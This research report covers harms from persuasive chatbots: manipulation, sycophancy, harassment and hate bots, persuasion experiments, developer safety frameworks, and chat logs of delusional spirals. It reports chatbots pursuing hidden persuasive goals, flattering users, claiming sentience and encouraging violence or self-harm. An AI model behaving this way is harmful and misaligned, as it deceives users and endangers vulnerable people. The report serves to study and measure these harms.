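# Harms from persuasive AI systems: manipulation into harmful acts, bullying and hate bots

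## What counts as manipulation, automated harassment and a hate bot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. Hundreds of millions of people encounter AI output every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, and much of its influence on them is harmless or even useful.

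In this report, manipulation covers cases in which a person hurts or kills themselves or someone else after a chatbot suggested, encouraged or helped with the act. Automated harassment is when an AI system abuses, threatens or impersonates a particular person, whether or not a user told it to. A hate bot is a chatbot or automated account that produces hateful content about a whole group, because its maker either intended this or failed to prevent it.

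### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. The term is neutral, since it also covers a doctor talking a patient out of smoking. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Google DeepMind, where most of them worked, now tests its own models with a method that builds on this distinction.

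Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases in a person's thinking, or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, whereas manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny. They search a chatbot's messages for eight signs of manipulation: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people or groups, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

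Deception is a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately makes another person believe something false. Much manipulation involves no deception. A friend who says "after all I've done for you" to make someone feel guilty may be telling the truth.

Coercion is not a form of persuasion. It uses force or threats to reduce a person's options, and the victim usually knows it is happening. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues called coercion by AI largely hypothetical, but that judgement is now out of date. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI systems that try to influence one another, treats coercion as threatening and imposing penalties. An AI system does not need a robot body to do this, because a program that can publish a web page can damage someone's reputation.

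These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a transcript, and researchers still disagree over how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One dispute is over whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert, and many philosophers treat covertness as central to it. Yet a user may know that a chatbot is making them feel guilty for logging off, and stay anyway. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for such cases, because in their account manipulation can stir up feelings that a person is aware of and that run against their better judgement.

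Intent is harder to deal with, because people normally manipulate on purpose and there is no settled way to say whether a chatbot has purposes. El-Sayed and colleagues largely avoid the problem by defining manipulative *output*, which they judge by the text's likely effect on the reader's reasoning. Their definition also covers text that reinforces a belief the reader already holds. This is important for chatbots because in several of the best-known cases the chatbot is accused mainly of agreeing with the user.

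### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good research on exercise and also shames a client about their body. The shaming is a process harm because it wrongs the client by exploiting their insecurity instead of appealing to their judgement, even if the client ignores it. If the client stops eating properly as a result, that is an outcome harm, which is damage caused by successful manipulation.

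Honest advice can do as much harm as manipulation. A coach who used only sound evidence to recommend a healthier diet might still trigger an eating disorder in a client prone to one. So a terrible outcome, such as a death after a long chatbot conversation, does not prove that anyone was manipulated.

Companies and lawmakers have mostly focused on outcomes. In 2024, for example, AI developers' policies forbade content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues thought this approach worked for clear cases but missed others, because advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experimenters cannot ethically cause serious harm in order to measure it, so in their own experiments Akbulut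 and colleagues counted manipulative cues to measure the process and used modest changes in people's opinions and spending as a stand-in for the outcome.

### How a chatbot gets its manner

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training shapes its manner and values, often using people's ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then answers many prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

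That last ingredient encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was one of several changes to the training. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT began to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it and OpenAI went ahead. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

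Participants in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reacted much as the trial users had. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and were more willing to use the same model again. Cheng and colleagues also broadened the definition of sycophancy beyond agreeing with what a user says. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that their actions made sense, it contradicts the statement but still flatters the person. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Researchers use the term in different ways, though, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that they have not clearly separated sycophancy from personalisation, the ordinary practice of adapting answers to a user.

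*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a chatbot could still be sycophantic if its developers stopped using user ratings entirely. The study tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, and preference training increased the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. The models were small and learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers rather than from users' clicks in a live product, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's account of its own update.

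An operator can also change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it, by using a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the operator gives the model before the conversation. OpenAI used a new system prompt as an emergency measure in April 2025, the night before it began restoring the older model. System prompts can also give a model a persona, or character to play, so the same model can be a homework helper in one app and a jealous boyfriend in another. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared models acting as plain assistants with the same models playing 275 characters, each created by its own system prompt.

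Many chatbots keep information about a user between conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues expected this to make the chatbots more persuasive, and also warned that long exchanges can influence users in steps too small to notice. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Companion chatbots combine memory with a persona, and companies offer them as a friend, partner or character rather than as a tool. Replika, one of the best known, had more than 10 million users by 2023, and companion apps as a whole have attracted tens of millions. This report treats them separately because of the trust users may place in them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautiously concludes that advice or affirmation from a trusted confidant may carry more emotional weight than the same words from an impersonal tool, but notes that there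 is little long-term evidence for adolescents. The line between companions and general assistants is not sharp, since people also confide in assistants such as ChatGPT and treat them as therapists (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*).

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act by itself, such as by browsing the web, sending messages or publishing pages. Extra software around the model lets it plan and keep track of a goal with much less human supervision. An agent can therefore carry out its own bad suggestions, whereas a chatbot's have no effect until a person acts on them.

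### Harassment and hate

Automated harassment can mean a person using an AI system to produce abuse, an agent targeting someone without being told to, or a companion chatbot verbally abusing its own user. As an example of the first, the *International AI Safety Report* lists fake content made to bully someone, often a child, among the known uses of AI. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified 658 instances of verbal abuse by the chatbot Replika in 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that its users had put on Reddit. Users chose which conversations to post, so the count is weak evidence of how often Replika insulted people.

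Harassment doesn't depend on persuasion, since a threat or a smear hurts its target whether or not the target believes it. Persuasion does matter for hatred of a group, which does part of its damage through an audience that may come to share it. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports interviews with trust and safety specialists, who described extremists using persona bots to persuade and recruit. That would be hate by design. Unintended hate is better known, and the standard example is Microsoft's Tay, which the company shut down after it began posting racist remarks. Zhang and colleagues' collection also includes 314 instances of prejudiced or discriminatory opinion from Replika, a supposedly non-judgemental chatbot.

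### Instigation, reinforcement and assistance

Zhang and colleagues sort harmful conversations by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. They give the chatbot four possible roles. As a perpetrator, it does the harm itself, for example by insulting the user. In the other three roles, it contributes to a person's act. An instigator prompts the act, an enabler reinforces it, and a facilitator assists with it.

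A man quarrelling with his neighbour about noise complains to a chatbot. If the chatbot proposes that he slash the neighbour's tyres, that is instigation. If he says he is going to slash them and the chatbot replies that the neighbour deserves it, that is reinforcement. If he asks for a threatening note to leave on the windscreen and the chatbot writes it, that is assistance.

Blame and causation depend on whether the system instigated, assisted or reinforced the harmful act. Instigation raises the question of whether the person would have had the idea anyway, and assistance that of whether they could have found the same help elsewhere. Reinforcement is the hardest to judge, because the person already intended to act and nobody can observe whether they would otherwise have cooled down. Agreeable chatbots also reinforce intentions without anyone planning it. One of the trust and safety specialists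 described chatbots that nobody had built to radicalise people, but which responded to a user's stated wish to carry out an attack with general encouragement to follow their dreams. Zhang and colleagues go further and count a mere failure to object as enabling. That is a broad reading, since failing to object is surely weaker than encouragement.

A single long conversation can contain all three, and researchers do not always separate them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, combines encouragement and facilitation of violence in one figure. The chatbot may also contribute almost nothing. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions among chatbot users, leaves open whether AI triggered the illness, amplified it or merely became part of its content, and finds that no reported case has established causation.

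### How much weight the evidence bears

A court finding is the strongest evidence of what happened in a particular case, followed by full chat logs, controlled experiments, self-reports and, last, the complaints that open lawsuits.

A court reaches a finding after hearing evidence that the other side could challenge. In the Windsor Castle case, listed in a table of incidents in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a man went to the castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the judge found him psychotic but criminally accountable. Such a finding settles the defendant's responsibility but does not measure how much the chatbot influenced him.

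Full chat logs preserve both sides of a conversation in order, so a reader can see who first raised an idea and how the chatbot answered, but they leave out the rest of the person's life. Of the five, only controlled experiments can isolate a cause, because they randomly assign people to chatbots. They rank third because they differ greatly from the cases. The 1,604 participants in Cheng and colleagues' two experiments dealt with everyday personal conflicts, and those who chatted live did so for eight rounds rather than for months.

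Self-reports are closer to the real harms but much less controlled. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from an online survey, some second-hand. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of them described delusional beliefs. People who answer such a survey have usually had something go wrong, so it can show what kinds of harm people report but not how common they are. Medical records are somewhat better because a clinician wrote them at the time, though often from what the patient said. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used hospital records in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* because earlier evidence on chatbots and psychosis consisted mainly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations.

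A complaint sets out a plaintiff's accusations, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to include. A message in a complaint may be genuine and still mislead a reader who has not seen the ones around it. After the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats". As the defendant, OpenAI has its own reasons for preferring other passages. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

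## Experiments on whether chatbots can change what people believe and do

The controlled experiments described here involved more than 100,000 people, who mostly discussed politics, money and everyday dilemmas. No ethics committee would let a chatbot urge participants towards suicide or violence, so researchers can only infer chatbots' influence on such acts from their influence on much less serious ones.

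### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In one policy study, the question was whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that often leaves people groggy and a slower one that does not.

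The researchers then assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Static cards.** The participant turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.
- **A model with a covert goal.** The participant chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. It had instructions to win them over to one side, but not to deceive them or invent facts.
- **A model also told to manipulate.** The model had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.

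Since the cards were one-sided too, the comparison shows what a conversation adds to a biased leaflet, not what it adds to silence.

The study used two measures of belief change. People who started on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, counted as having a strengthened belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 40 and talked to a model opposing the policy had to end at 20 or below to count. People who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint.

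Participants then faced two decisions that they thought were real. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaigning charity. In finance they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their investment plan. In health they could ask to consult an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

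### Working out an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. The calculation is easiest to follow using their table for the finance participants who were undecided or already leaned towards the fund on offer.

| Condition | Belief strengthened | Not strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Static cards | 99 | 489 |
| Model also told to manipulate | 316 | 328 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. For the cards that is 99 ÷ 489 = 0.2025, and for the model it is 316 ÷ 328 = 0.9634. The odds ratio is 0.9634 ÷ 0.2025 = 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

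The margin of error for the 4.76 figure comes from the same four numbers. Their reciprocals (1/99 + 1/489 + 1/316 + 1/328) add up to 0.0184, whose square root is 0.1355. Multiplying that by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, gives 0.266. The natural logarithm of 4.76 is 1.560. Subtracting and adding 0.266, then converting both results back from logarithms, gives a 95% interval of 3.65 to 6.21.

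The model strengthened the belief of 49% of its group, and the cards strengthened the belief of 17% of theirs. The first share is about 2.9 times the second, so the odds ratio of 4.76 does not mean that 4.76 times as many people changed.

### Results by subject

Each cell in the table below gives two odds ratios, the first for the model with only a covert goal and the second for the model also told to manipulate.

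| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.39 / 1.46 | 3.53 / 4.76 | 0.73 / 1.04 |
| Flipped belief | 1.83 / 2.10 | 3.05 / 3.44 | 0.79 / 1.42 |
| Signed petition or sought adviser | 1.25 / 1.34 | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38 / 1.52 | 1.02 / 1.16 |

The model changed beliefs more than it changed actions. The share of people who signed the petition rose from 34% with the cards to 40% with the manipulative model, and the share who staked their bonus on their investment plan rose from 52% to 62%. The second result partly measures confidence, since people could stake the money on whichever plan they had chosen. The differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

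In health, however, the model with only a covert goal was less persuasive than the cards. It strengthened the belief of 50% of its group, compared with 58% for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its script on medical subjects. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

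Differences between the cards explain much of the gap between subjects. Finance had the highest odds ratio largely because its cards were very weak. The manipulative model strengthened belief in only 49% of people in finance, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. For flipped beliefs, however, the figure was higher in finance than in health, at 65% against 55%.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action.

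### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model search the policy conversations for their eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the model given only a covert goal. A model with a goal may therefore use guilt or fear without being told to.

The manipulative model used cues more than three times as often as the other version, but the two were about equally good at changing people's views on policy. One likely reason is that about 70% of the manipulative model's replies contained no cue. Both versions also offered ordinary arguments, and the outcome measures cannot separate the effect of those arguments from the effect of cues such as guilt trips.

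People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to be persuaded where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

The cue counts are uncertain. The judging model correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. No one counted cues in the finance and health conversations, where the instruction to manipulate did sometimes change more beliefs.

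### Facts, true and false

Larger trials suggest that a chatbot persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be persuasive shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people retained roughly 36–42% of the original change.

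The extra claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. This makes rational persuasion harder to tell apart from manipulation, since a long series of factual claims looks like an appeal to reason but people can't check 25 of them in the middle of a chat.

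AI also out-persuades skilled people by writing more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and the AI wrote 294. When the researchers held the AI to human length and typing speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since received extra coaching.

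Chatbots can also use arguments to spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards made little difference.

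Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points. Belief still rose because true statements can mislead when they are carefully selected and presented without context. Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

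The new beliefs were fairly easy to undo. In the first experiment, a second chatbot corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, though, a user misled by a chatbot may never get such a correction.

### Hidden goals in personal advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied conversations closer to those people have with a chatbot they confide in. Their 233 participants worked through imaginary dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

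In the emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial dilemmas, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral assistant, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The list of tactics made almost no difference, much as the instruction to manipulate made little difference in the DeepMind policy studies. At least three-quarters of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional dilemmas, fewer than one in ten mentioned an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them directly about one.

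### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

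Those eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, people whose chatbot had behaved normally until then had a single openly persuasive conversation with it, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

In the secret condition, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Even among people who received at least one secret argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The passages naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

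This experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change its users' politics with a hidden instruction. It is less reassuring about users in crisis, because the chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up politics, whereas someone who is suicidal or furious with a colleague may talk about little else every night.

### From changed minds to actions

Changing someone's mind is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a model about one of eight real petitions or, as a control, about something unrelated. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

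The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05), though that is too few combinations to rule out a modest link. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for the best strategy, which combined all the others.

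An exploratory analysis found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the petition at the start, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In the previous section's terms, the chatbot increased signatures more by reinforcement than by instigation. Many of the cases later in this report are similar, in that the user already had the belief or grievance.

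Belief can also change without much effect on behaviour. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat. The three models that raised belief by 16 to 23 points barely increased people's willingness to post in favour of the theory. People may have been wary of looking foolish in public, which would not stop them from acting in private.

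### Advice to cheat and advice that flatters

Signing a petition is not wrong, so these results don't show whether a chatbot can talk people into doing something they know they should not. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,572 people who could lie for money. Participants first received advice from either a person or an AI system. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, and the AI's advice had as much effect as human advice. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference.

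The team's published version, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), reports that advice encouraging honesty did not make people more honest. One plausible explanation is that the dishonest advice gave people an excuse to do what they were already tempted to do, which would make this another case of reinforcement. The sums were small, and the lie had no obvious victim.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to try to repair the relationship, and they trusted the model more. Its responses mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to take that person's point of view into account, which may be why users felt less need to make amends.

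This result matters for the cases that follow because the model had no hidden goal and did not try to persuade anyone. Taking the user's side was enough to make people less considerate towards someone who was not in the conversation. However, Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated intention to apologise or put things right, which is very different from an intention to hurt someone.

### From small stakes to grave acts

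These experiments make it plausible that a chatbot could contribute to a serious act, but they cannot show how often or how strongly. Most people have far stronger reasons not to kill themselves or attack someone than not to sign a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues are unsure whether their petition results would apply even to vaccination or dieting.

The choice of participants may bias the results in the opposite direction. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing, but this removed the people most likely to come to harm. Susceptibility varies even among ordinary volunteers. When the unsafeguarded GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by about 14 points on average, but 7% of people moved by at least 40 points.

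The conversations in the court cases were also far longer, but persuasion does not necessarily grow in proportion to the time spent talking. Velez and colleagues found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. But the arguments in that study were brief asides, and the chatbot did not have the kind of relationship with the user that a companion chatbot has.

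Even if an ethics committee approved a trial on violent acts, the trial could miss an effect that is serious across a whole population. As an invented example, suppose that one person in 100,000 would commit a certain violent act during a study, and that a chatbot raised the odds by a third, as the manipulative model did for petitions. With about 3,400 people per group, as in the DeepMind studies, researchers would expect 0.03 acts in one group and 0.05 in the other, so they would almost certainly see none. Among 100 million users, the same increase would mean roughly 340 additional acts.

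### Does it help to tell users?

Warning people that they are talking to an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them, does not seem to protect them much. Disclosure made no difference in the dishonesty experiment. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the openly persuasive chatbot changed people's minds even though they could tell it was trying to.

Pointing out specific tactics as they happen looks more promising. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words, and explained the tactic and the possible motive behind it. The beliefs of people who saw these labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who didn't. They also considered the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

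In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version of the warnings, most ignored a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, but they read short labels attached to the messages themselves.

In this experiment the researchers had given the chatbot a hidden objective, so there was always something to expose. A company using such labels would have to detect manipulation reliably, which is difficult given how badly the DeepMind judge did on hard examples. It would also have to publicise its own product's faults. The labels may also do little about sycophancy, since a user who believes the chatbot is right to agree with them has no obvious reason to resist.

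### How developers use the results

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. In November 2025 the company included early results from Akbulut and colleagues in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. In their 2026 paper, Akbulut and colleagues recommend using similar tests to govern the release of new models.

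In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had tracked it as one of four risks in the first version in 2023. The company said that the framework was for severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion through measures including a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

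Both companies were thinking mainly of large-scale harm. A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would not cross either line, however clear the evidence, so preventing such deaths depends on a company's everyday safeguards.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and look for changes in its answers. This could reveal a new hidden instruction about politics. It would be much less likely to reveal how the chatbot treats a distressed user after months of conversation, unless the auditors also recreated that conversation.

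## How long conversations with an agreeable chatbot strengthen false beliefs

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user is nearly certain of it. The most direct evidence of how these spirals develop comes from the chat logs of people who have been through them.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a March 2026 paper from a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. All 19 people who supplied the logs said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and some had appeared in well-known news stories. About 81% of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12% with its successor, GPT-5.

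One user concluded from a chatbot's erroneous explanation of physics that they had invented a way to see into the future. The chatbot flattered the user for deciding to notify space agencies. Another user, who was writing a screenplay, asked the chatbot to play one of the characters and fell in love with it. A third, who was discussing whether AI is sentient, showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved the sentience of AI. Moore told Stanford University (2026) that some users "think that they've found a uniquely conscious chatbot".

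The team wrote 28 codes, each describing a behavior that might appear in a message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user threatening someone. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code, and scores above a cutoff counted as a match.

To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one without seeing the model's answer. The model's answer matched the majority's for 77.9% of messages. Some matches would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often the model and the people each answered yes, they would have agreed on 48.9% of messages by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57, which is moderate. Agreement among the people was only slightly higher, at 0.61 on a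 similar measure.

The model flagged 299 matches, of which people rejected 116, but it missed only 8 of the 191 that people found. The study's rates are therefore probably too high, though some codes are much more reliable than others. The table below gives the rate for six chatbot behaviours, averaged across participants, and the results of the check.

| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
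|---|---|---|
| Affirming or encouraging the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Giving the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restating what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claiming or implying sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressing romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

More than 70% of chatbot messages were labelled as sycophantic in at least one way. The figures for sentience and romance look reliable, but the figure for grand significance could be far too high.

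### Romance, sentience and the length of a conversation

When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the other tended to reciprocate. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. The odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline.

The team also tested whether such messages came before longer conversations, using this regression:

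log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (behaviour present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed)

The value e^β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the behaviour to the length without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer when the chatbot claimed sentience.

This result mostly means that romance is more common in long conversations, perhaps because it takes time to develop. The regression compares messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through, when a long conversation always has more left than a short one, so it does not show that romance kept people talking. The team accepts that the topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

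### Replies to violent and suicidal messages

The researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing a wish to hurt someone, and confirmed 82 of 133. They also confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide and self-harm. They then looked at how the chatbot responded within the next three messages. A reply could count in more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After 82 violent messages | After 69 suicidal or self-harm messages |
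|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 50 (59.6%) | 47 (66.2%) |
| Discouraged the act | 14 (16.7%) | 40 (56.4%) |
| Encouraged or helped with the act | 28 (33.3%) | 7 (9.9%) |

The percentages are as published, and the counts follow from the team's statistical method, which adds two imaginary messages to each group to steady the estimates. The figure for encouraging violence is therefore 28 ÷ 84 rather than 28 ÷ 82. One sentence in the paper gives 17%, but this appears to be a mistake, since a figure caption and the team's online summary both give 33.3%.

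In one case, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

The finding that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases is uncertain. The researchers checked all the users' violent messages but not all the chatbot's replies. In the 20-message check of the code for encouraging or assisting violence, people confirmed only three of the ten messages the model had flagged. A flagged reply to a real threat is more likely to be genuine than one from elsewhere in the logs, but some of the 28 cases of encouragement are probably false alarms. The code for discouraging violence was equally unreliable, so its count of 14 may be too high as well. The study also involved few people. Only two of the 19 participants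 wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones.

### What 19 volunteers can show

The sample consists of people who were harmed, knew it and were willing to share their logs, so it cannot show how common spirals are. It also cannot show that these chatbots were unusually sycophantic, because many harmless conversations contain praise and restatement, and the team did not code a comparison group of satisfied users. The team says its codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot be used to identify delusional conversations.

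The logs also vary widely in length. One person contributed 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and five people contributed a single conversation each. The team had no medical diagnoses for the participants, and the logs often left out part of a person's chatbot use.

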